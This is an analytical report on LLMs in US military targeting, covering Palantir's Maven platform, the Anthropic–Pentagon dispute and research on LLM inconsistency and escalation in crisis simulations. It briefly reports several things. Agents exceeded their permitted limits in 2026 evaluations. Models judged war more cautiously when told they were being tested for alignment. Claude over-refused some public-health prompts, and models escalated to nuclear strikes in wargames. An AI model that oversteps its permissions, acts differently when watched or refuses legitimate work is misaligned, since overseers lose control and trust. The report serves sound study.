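In this example, the LLM is used mainly for the step in one row of the table. That step produces the reason for attacking a vehicle on the map, and the people who approve the strike may rely on what the LLM wrote.

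### How Palantir connects an LLM to the platform

Palantir connects LLMs to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). According to CSIS, AIP includes Maven Threads, which lets users ask questions about documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build, test and release functions that run on an LLM without writing code.

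With Maven Logic, staff could receive an LLM's output without anyone typing a question. For example, an officer might build a function that reads every incoming report, picks out any vehicle and location it mentions, and adds them to a list of possible targets. A colleague who later opens the list may not know that an LLM compiled it.

The platform can also pass the results of other companies' AI to an LLM. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which MSS received detections from drone sensors and passed them to an AIP agent, which wrote insights and recommended next steps. In a 2023 demonstration video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action, and uses the same interface to start carrying one out. Palantir made the video to illustrate future capabilities, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted to build than of what any headquarters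 does.

For several years, different offices were responsible for the two kinds of AI. From 2022, the NGA produced the image-recognition models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managed the text-based functions. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that office to take over all of MSS. He also made the platform a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

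### The evidence on speed and scale

The figure of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the corps could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which handled targets that appeared at short notice.

The true saving may be smaller, because an exercise is easier than a war. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. Most of the Scarlet Dragon gain must therefore have come from image recognition and from having all the data on one map, so it is weak evidence of what an LLM adds.

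An unnamed NGA official told Manson that LLMs produce a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 100 minutes would take 10 with image recognition and 2 with an LLM as well, so image recognition would save 90 minutes and the LLM 8. The official's agency was responsible for Maven's image-recognition models, which is a reason for some caution, particularly about the tenfold figure.

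Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, has claimed a much larger reduction in work. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports his statement that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work would have fallen from 4,000 hours to 4, a thousandfold reduction, compared with fiftyfold for the NGA official's two figures combined. That one person would have about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar may have been counting only the scheduling of aircraft and weapons against targets that other people had already checked, which software can do very quickly.

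The largest operational test so far began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, whereas experts cited in RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026) put it at roughly twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq. If the US military managed about half as many strikes in 2003 without this software, MSS can't have increased its strike capacity tenfold. The tenfold figure makes more sense as an estimate of the increase in how many targets a staff of a given size can process.

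The first day is also a poor measure of how fast people and software find new targets, because staffs prepare target lists long before a war. If the 96 hours in which US forces hit 2,000 targets were the first four days of the war, the rate fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of about 330 a day over the next three. That drop would fit a campaign that began with a prepared list, although US forces may also have run short of good targets or decided to save munitions.

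Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, according to RTÉ. This is plausible for searching a month of detections or sorting reports, but less so for working out who is inside a building, which may take days of watching however fast the software is.

None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS judges that MSS can speed up targeting without a loss of analytical rigour. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. That use came before LLMs, so the finding doesn't show whether the present system is better or worse, but it is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is also more careful.

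### Did Claude choose targets in Iran?

Much of the press coverage described Claude as central to the campaign. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carries a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with MSS said that MSS was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritize targets. The Post described Claude as embedded in the system. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, also citing the Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and gave precise coordinates. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

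In these accounts, "the system" suggests and ranks targets, and that system includes image recognition, databases and ranking software as well as an LLM. Precise coordinates are more likely to come from sensors and mapping software than from Claude. "Automated reasoning" could equally mean an LLM drafting a legal argument or software checking a target against written rules.

Forecast International argues that commentators have overstated Claude's role. It cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who describes Claude as coordinating the other parts of the platform. On this view, Claude does not detect objects or directly recommend targets, and the staff could work without it by doing more steps by hand. Forecast International also argues that the programs that combine data and assess damage are older than LLMs, so Palantir must have added Claude to a system that already worked.

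The history shows that MSS doesn't need an LLM, but not how staff used the one they had in 2026. The claim that Claude made no direct recommendations is weaker, because helping with targets is hard to distinguish from recommending them. If an officer asks which of 40 sites matter most to the enemy's missile force and Claude names six, Claude has in effect ranked targets, regardless of what Palantir calls the function. Forecast International also describes its own account of how MSS is built as somewhat speculative.

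According to Stan, Sankar denies that AI picks targets and describes targeting as a process. Cooper and Forecast International also say that humans make the final choice. These statements are compatible with the Post's account, since software can suggest hundreds of targets while people approve each one.

Public sources do not establish how many of the first 1,000 targets were first suggested by software, or whether an LLM produced any of the ranking. It is also not public what questions officers put to Claude, which tools it could use, or how often they rejected its output. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site of the strike on a school in the city of Minab, and an unpublished Pentagon inquiry leaves AI's part in the strike unresolved. On present evidence, Claude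 probably helped staff to search, summarise and compare information about targets, but it has not been shown to have generated the target list.

### Which models run in the system now

Claude no longer runs in MSS. In February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. American forces nevertheless used Claude in the Iran war, as CBS News reported and *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) recounts.

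Replacing Claude took months, partly because a company has to do a lot of work before its model can run on a classified network. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago", along with about 90 percent of classified work overall (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The change in MSS therefore probably came around the middle of the year.

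Later events fit Michael's account. On September 25 ABC News' *Federal appeals court declines to block Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had failed to get the designation suspended. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools; Prensa Libre republished the article as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). A few days later Sankar said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude.

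Michael named OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as two of the replacements that people use on Maven. Sankar's list for the whole Pentagon also includes Google's models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar said the people who build AI applications choose which model to use.

Michael said that users on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. This is weak evidence about quality, because the Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court and users can like an answer that is wrong. Sankar's statement that the change had no operational impact supports the view that Claude was never essential. But language models may still do important work even if one can replace another, just as an army can change radio suppliers and still need radios.

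The change also limits what anyone can learn from Claude's performance in the Iran campaign in March, because different models now do the same work. Two analysts who ask about the same warehouse through applications built on different models might receive different plans, one to strike and the other to wait.

### Other military uses

Reporters also linked Claude to the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026. CSIS notes that the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system. The reports don't establish whether Claude helped choose targets or only summarised intelligence for the planners.

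Some uses affect targeting indirectly. Before American staff can give intelligence about a target to an ally, they have to check the rules on disclosing it, which is slow. MSS has a tool for this, with a library of the relevant policies that staff can search using an LLM. Since the Minab strike, CENTCOM has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If that includes LLMs, the same kind of model may now help to propose targets and to check them.

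Outside these classified systems, staff have less capable tools. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offers chatbots from several companies. An official told Vincent in September that they could not use it to build agents or connect the models to other software. A chatbot with those restrictions can help draft a document but can't search a target database or send an order.

The Pentagon is also trying to bring plain-language control closer to the weapons. Manson told RTÉ in March that it was offering $100 million in a competition to produce, within six months, swarms of autonomous drones that people control by voice. Such a swarm needs software to turn a spoken order into instructions for each drone, as an LLM does in Scout AI's Fury.

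There is less evidence from other countries. NATO's communications agency acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Forecast International, and CSIS counts NATO allies among the users of MSS. The platform has therefore spread beyond the United States, but this doesn't establish that any ally uses an LLM to choose targets, because the platform's map, image recognition and weapon matching all work without one.

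## What each system is able and allowed to do

A Phalanx gun can't hit anything much more than 5.5 km away because its rounds don't travel any further. An LLM has no range limit of this kind, and what it can do in an attack depends on its instructions, its training, the data and tools that people connect to it, and its supplier's contract. People can change most of these without altering the model. A dispute over its contract with Anthropic led the Pentagon to blacklist the company in 2026.

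### Limits in the weapon and limits around the model

Some of a narrow weapon's limits are physical. Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and a Harpy carries one warhead, which limits the damage a software fault can do before someone reloads the gun or launches another munition. Other limits are settings, such as the speeds at which Phalanx treats an object as a threat. Crews can change the settings, but only within what the weapon's sensor can detect. A Harpy's sensor detects only radio signals.

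Instructions are the weakest limit on an LLM. An instruction never to recommend a strike near a school is only text in the prompt. It makes such recommendations much less likely, but the model can still produce them, and anyone who can edit the prompt can delete the instruction.

Users can't easily delete a model's training. Developers make a model decline certain requests by adjusting its weights until a refusal becomes the most probable answer, but this method is imprecise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies use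 separate versions called Claude Gov. In September Vincent reported that the Pentagon was deploying "military-tuned" models, which suggests that other developers also adjust their models for military customers.

The data and tools a model can access set a firmer limit, because ordinary software enforces that limit. A model that isn't connected to a drone can't launch it, even if it repeatedly writes "launch the drone."

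| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it | Does it hold if the software or model makes an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and magazine | How far and how often a weapon can strike | The manufacturer, by altering the hardware | Yes |
| Signal library and search area | What a radar-hunting munition attacks, and where | The crew, before launch | Only if the matching and navigation still work |
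| Instructions to an LLM | Its task and how it answers | Anyone who can edit the prompt | No |
| Training to refuse | Which requests the model tends to decline | The developer, usually by training a new version | No |
| Data and tools | What an LLM can read and set in motion | The platform's builders, and some users | Yes, if separate software checks every request |
| Supply contract | What the customer may do with the model | The customer and the supplier | It has no effect on the software |

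### One model, three jobs

Suppose a headquarters uses one LLM for a year without retraining it. At first, staff paste reports into the prompt and the model summarises them. The chatbots on GenAI.mil can do little more.

The staff then connect the model to a database of detected vehicles and let it write to the target list. It can now search for missile launchers, compare them with the commander's priorities and put six of them at the top of the list. Maven Agent Studio and the agent tool Tucker reported on make this general kind of connection.

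Finally, the staff add a tool that sends tasks to drones. Each request specifies a drone, a task and a place. The model that summarised reports in January can now send out drones, with no change to its weights.

Companies and military writers often call the use of AI agents in planning and fighting "agentic warfare". The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced the Agent Network project in its AI strategy of January 9 (Department of War, 2026). The project is to develop agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The published strategy doesn't specify which of those steps an agent may carry out without approval.

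Controlling a drone swarm by language takes several stages. A commander might say, "Watch the bridge and both roads until dark." Speech recognition turns the order into text, and other software adds the available drones' positions and battery levels and the place names on the map. The LLM splits the order into jobs and writes each one in a fixed format, assigning one drone to the bridge, one to each road and a fourth to replace whichever runs low on battery first. Ordinary software checks that the jobs are possible. The flight software on each drone then works out a route and avoids the other drones. Scout AI's Fury divides the work similarly, although smaller models on the vehicles handle part of the last stage.

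If the only tasks available are "go to", "watch" and "return", the system is a surveillance system. Adding "strike" makes it a weapon if the drones are armed. The commander's words then largely determine what the system attacks, as the signal library does for the Harpy, but they are far less exact. "Clear the road" could mean moving a barrier, warning drivers or attacking every vehicle in sight.

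The Pentagon is trying to build this kind of link through a $100 million competition for voice-controlled swarms. The January strategy also includes Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies test AI-enabled ways of fighting. The published description of Swarm Forge doesn't cover how people would command a swarm.

### Two restrictions in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy that applied to them was looser than the commercial one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

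Nothing in the software enforced those two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov did include a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

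The restrictions also didn't cover most targeting work. Using Claude to help propose targets isn't autonomous warfare in the ordinary sense of the term if people approve each strike.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make a model act as people intend.

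Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law gives little protection against such surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

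The Pentagon held that it must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military relies on.

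Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious flaw in any contract covering missile defence, since a ship's crew may have less than a minute to act. But it doesn't justify removing the restriction altogether, because the two sides could have written exceptions for such cases in advance.

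Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would have interfered with an operation.

The disagreement was about lawful uses that Anthropic considered unsafe. If the law already prohibited everything the two restrictions covered, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting them.

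### The designation and the two court cases

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company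 was a potential saboteur.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
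| Main ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Cancels that designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems |
| Still undecided | The government's appeal against an earlier injunction, as of October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as of November 20 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's evidence was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also set aside the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order, according to Clearinghouse's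 litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it can't turn Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones.

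The Pentagon's best argument is that it depends on the developer's choices each time it adopts a new model, even if nobody can alter the copy already installed. It would do so often, since Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. But the Pentagon would depend in the same way on any company that trains its own models. The majority itself said that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential.

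In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not restrictions a company states openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Seventeen former officials argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

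On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors build for those systems, but it can't forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other business.

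### The terms for other companies

CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did, and his January order applies to their contracts too. "Any lawful use" is therefore the Pentagon's standard term, and a supplier that accepts it without exceptions gives up the kind of restriction Anthropic tried to keep.

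OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was criticising a direct competitor that had just won the work. If the layer is software that blocks certain requests, it could restrict use more effectively than Anthropic's contract, which couldn't block anything. That would depend on what the layer blocks and who can switch it off.

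The White House's June memorandum on AI and national security makes it harder for a supplier to keep such control. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. It also bars a supplier from disabling, degrading or materially changing a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen argues that the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer has little say in that decision once it has delivered the model.

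### Can permissions make a general model narrow?

A general-purpose model's wider abilities may matter little if the platform gives it very few permissions. Suppose officers check and approve 40 sites, and the only tool connected to the model accepts the numbers of six of them. The model can choose any of 3,838,380 combinations, but ordinary software will reject a seventh site, a site that isn't on the list, or any other text the model writes. For that one action, the model is about as tightly limited as a Harpy with its signal library, and perhaps more tightly, since people have checked each site individually and not just a type of signal.

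The argument that permissions can narrow a general-purpose model is convincing for commands in a fixed format, but much weaker for text that people read. If the model also explains in prose why each site matters, checking its output against a list of permitted values can't establish whether the explanation is true. Officers who believe a false explanation may add the wrong site to the next target list. Permissions therefore do least to narrow the summarising of reports, even though that seems the most harmless use.

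Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody planned. If a model is permitted only to read reports and send messages, but a colleague uses Maven Logic to copy every location in those messages to the target list, the model can add targets. Agents may also bypass their permissions on their own. In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents exceeded their intended limits.

A model's permissions are also easy to loosen. One person can add a tool to a model in an afternoon, whereas engineers would have to replace most of a Phalanx to make it a weapon against distant buildings. In the January strategy, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive non-statutory requirements, and he told officials to treat risk "as if we were at war". Officers who want to keep a model's permissions narrow may have to defend those limits against pressure from this policy.

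Narrow weapons can also change. An update might let a Switchblade pick targets without the operator who picks them now, but it would still be a small munition with one warhead and a short flight time. A general-purpose model has no such physical limits. To determine how narrow a system built on one is, an assessor has to check everything the model is connected to, and check again whenever someone adds a connection.

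## How far behaviour can be predicted

A list of a system's connections and permissions shows what it could do, but officers also need to know what it will probably do. The usual word for that, "predictable", has several meanings. *Mystery Machines* (2020), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted "significant ambiguity" about what the word means for military AI.

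A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. It is foreseeable if an operator can tell in advance what it will do in the field. A landmine is highly repeatable, because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who lays it can't foresee who will step on it. An article in the trade publication Verdict describes autonomous weapons in general as "triggered by the environment, rather than the user".

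### The gun and the image classifier

The Phalanx software applies written tests, so the same radar measurements should always lead to the same decision. A small change in those measurements alters the decision only near the limits of its settings. If the crew sets the minimum speed at 200 metres a second, the gun ignores an object at 199 and may fire at one at 201. The crew knows exactly where this change happens and can keep the limit well above the speed of a friendly helicopter.

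An image classifier is about as repeatable as the gun if it runs on one processor with fixed weights. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of the arithmetic involved. A graphics processor did the same large multiplication 1,000 times and gave identical results every time.

Stability is a bigger problem. Suppose a drone attacks when its classifier gives "tank" a probability above 0.9. The classifier scores a vehicle 4.0 for tank, 1.5 for lorry and 1.0 for bus, which makes the probability of "tank" 0.88, so the drone flies on. If a change in the light raises the tank score to 4.2, the probability becomes 0.903 and the drone attacks. The gun also has a sharp cut-off, but engineers can find the classifier's cut-off only by testing it on many pictures.

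### How temperature makes an LLM's answers vary

An LLM usually has deliberate randomness as well. The model computes a score z for every token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₖ / T))

At a temperature of 1, this is the same formula the classifier uses. The classifier's software then picks the class with the highest probability, whereas the LLM's software draws a token at random according to the calculated probabilities.

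Suppose an LLM is writing about the missile launcher parked by the warehouse. It has written "The best option is to", and only three words have any real chance of coming next: "strike" with a score of 2.0, "follow" with 1.5 and "wait" with 0.5.

| Temperature | "strike" | "follow" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

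If five officers ask the same question, they will all get the same word about 5% of the time at temperature 1 and about 67% of the time at temperature 0.2.

A longer answer has more chances to diverge. If the most likely token has a 99% chance of being chosen at each of 200 steps, the model has only a 13% chance of producing the most likely text. Most differences in the text are harmless, since "the launcher left at dawn" and "at dawn the launcher left" lead to the same decision, but a difference matters when it changes the model's advice.

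### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

The formula can't divide by a temperature of zero, so at that setting the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, and many users assume it makes the model's output repeatable.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

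The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours one at a time, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the fours together first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that up to 1,240.

A server normally processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software picks an order of addition that is fast for a batch of that size. Batch size depends on how many people are using the server. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request lands in. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how tiny differences in the scores can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly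 tied. Every later token then depends on that one.

Rounding could reverse "strike" and "follow" if their scores were almost tied, but not in the example above, where they are half a point apart. Changing the batch doesn't always change the answer either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a small Qwen model, both alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at the 58th token.

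Hardware and batch size can also affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits.

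Small differences matter more with agents, because each step's output becomes input for the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that early variation can change an agent's path and its final result. If an agent has a 95% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of ten steps, it has about a 60% chance of repeating the whole sequence.

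### Asking the same military question again

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested how much this variation affects military advice. They asked five LLMs to advise the US president in an invented crisis with China over Taiwan. For each model, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times. Their inconsistency score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording scored 0.37. They treated 0.25 as a cautious sign of a real difference in meaning.

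The answers from all five models varied far more than synonyms or rearranged sentences could explain. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops. The second advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. Both also recommended going to the United Nations, but the rest of their advice would require a president to do quite different things.

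A much larger study of newer models, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 9,514 prompts to eight LLMs five times each, for about 380,000 answers. The prompts came from 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

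A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. A model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 84% of the time would produce roughly the same 43% overall. For 24% of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of random sampling, because the researchers also shuffled the order of the options on every run. In the escalation scenarios, though, the shuffling probably explains little of the disagreement, because models chose each position on the list 17% to 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no influence.

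Some questions produced almost no variation. In scenarios about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed on 99% of prompts, and nearly all were against it. The temperature was the same, so the difference came from the questions. Random sampling makes answers least predictable when a model gives several options similar scores, and an officer may well want advice most in those cases.

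A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

### Small changes in the prompt

Two officers will rarely type the same question in the same words. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of their crisis prompt with the same meaning and ran them on four OpenAI models at temperature zero. For three models, rewording caused about as much variation as sampling at temperature 0.2. GPT-4 was less sensitive to rewording. Lowering the temperature therefore removes only part of the variation a headquarters would see.

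Adding one sentence to a prompt can have a larger effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every combination ten times with the basic prompt and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

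The extra sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's ratings fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 afterwards.

This is a harder test than rewording, because the sentence carries information and might make a human adviser more careful too, but the facts about the war stayed the same. Officers who use an LLM through a targeting platform may never see the standing instructions in its prompt, so they may not know that a sentence like this is affecting its advice.

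Average behaviour can be easier to predict than a single answer. *The Prompt War* (2025) gave several older models 128 descriptions of a possible war, 100 times each. The factors behind the answers were "remarkably consistent across models", and public support and the probability of victory generally mattered much more than the costs. An analyst could therefore predict that better odds would make a model more likely to favour war. But an officer who asks only once gets one answer, which may be hard to predict from the average.

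### Foreseeing what a model will do in a crisis

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that LLMs can change course abruptly. They had an LLM play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored the actions for severity. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern for predicting these jumps.

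*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows more clearly how this can mislead an observer. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, against each other and against copies of themselves, in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

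GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but it won six out of eight when there was one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which goes up to 1,000, rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 with a deadline. Any score above 850 is at least a threat of a strategic nuclear strike.

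The other models did not predict the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record when it forecast a conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a rule simulating accidents then turned into full nuclear war. Officers who had used a model only for unhurried tasks could similarly misjudge how it would behave under time pressure.

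Twelve games are too few to measure the size of this effect. Payne also wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The rules gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, so escalation was partly just good strategy.

### New versions of a model

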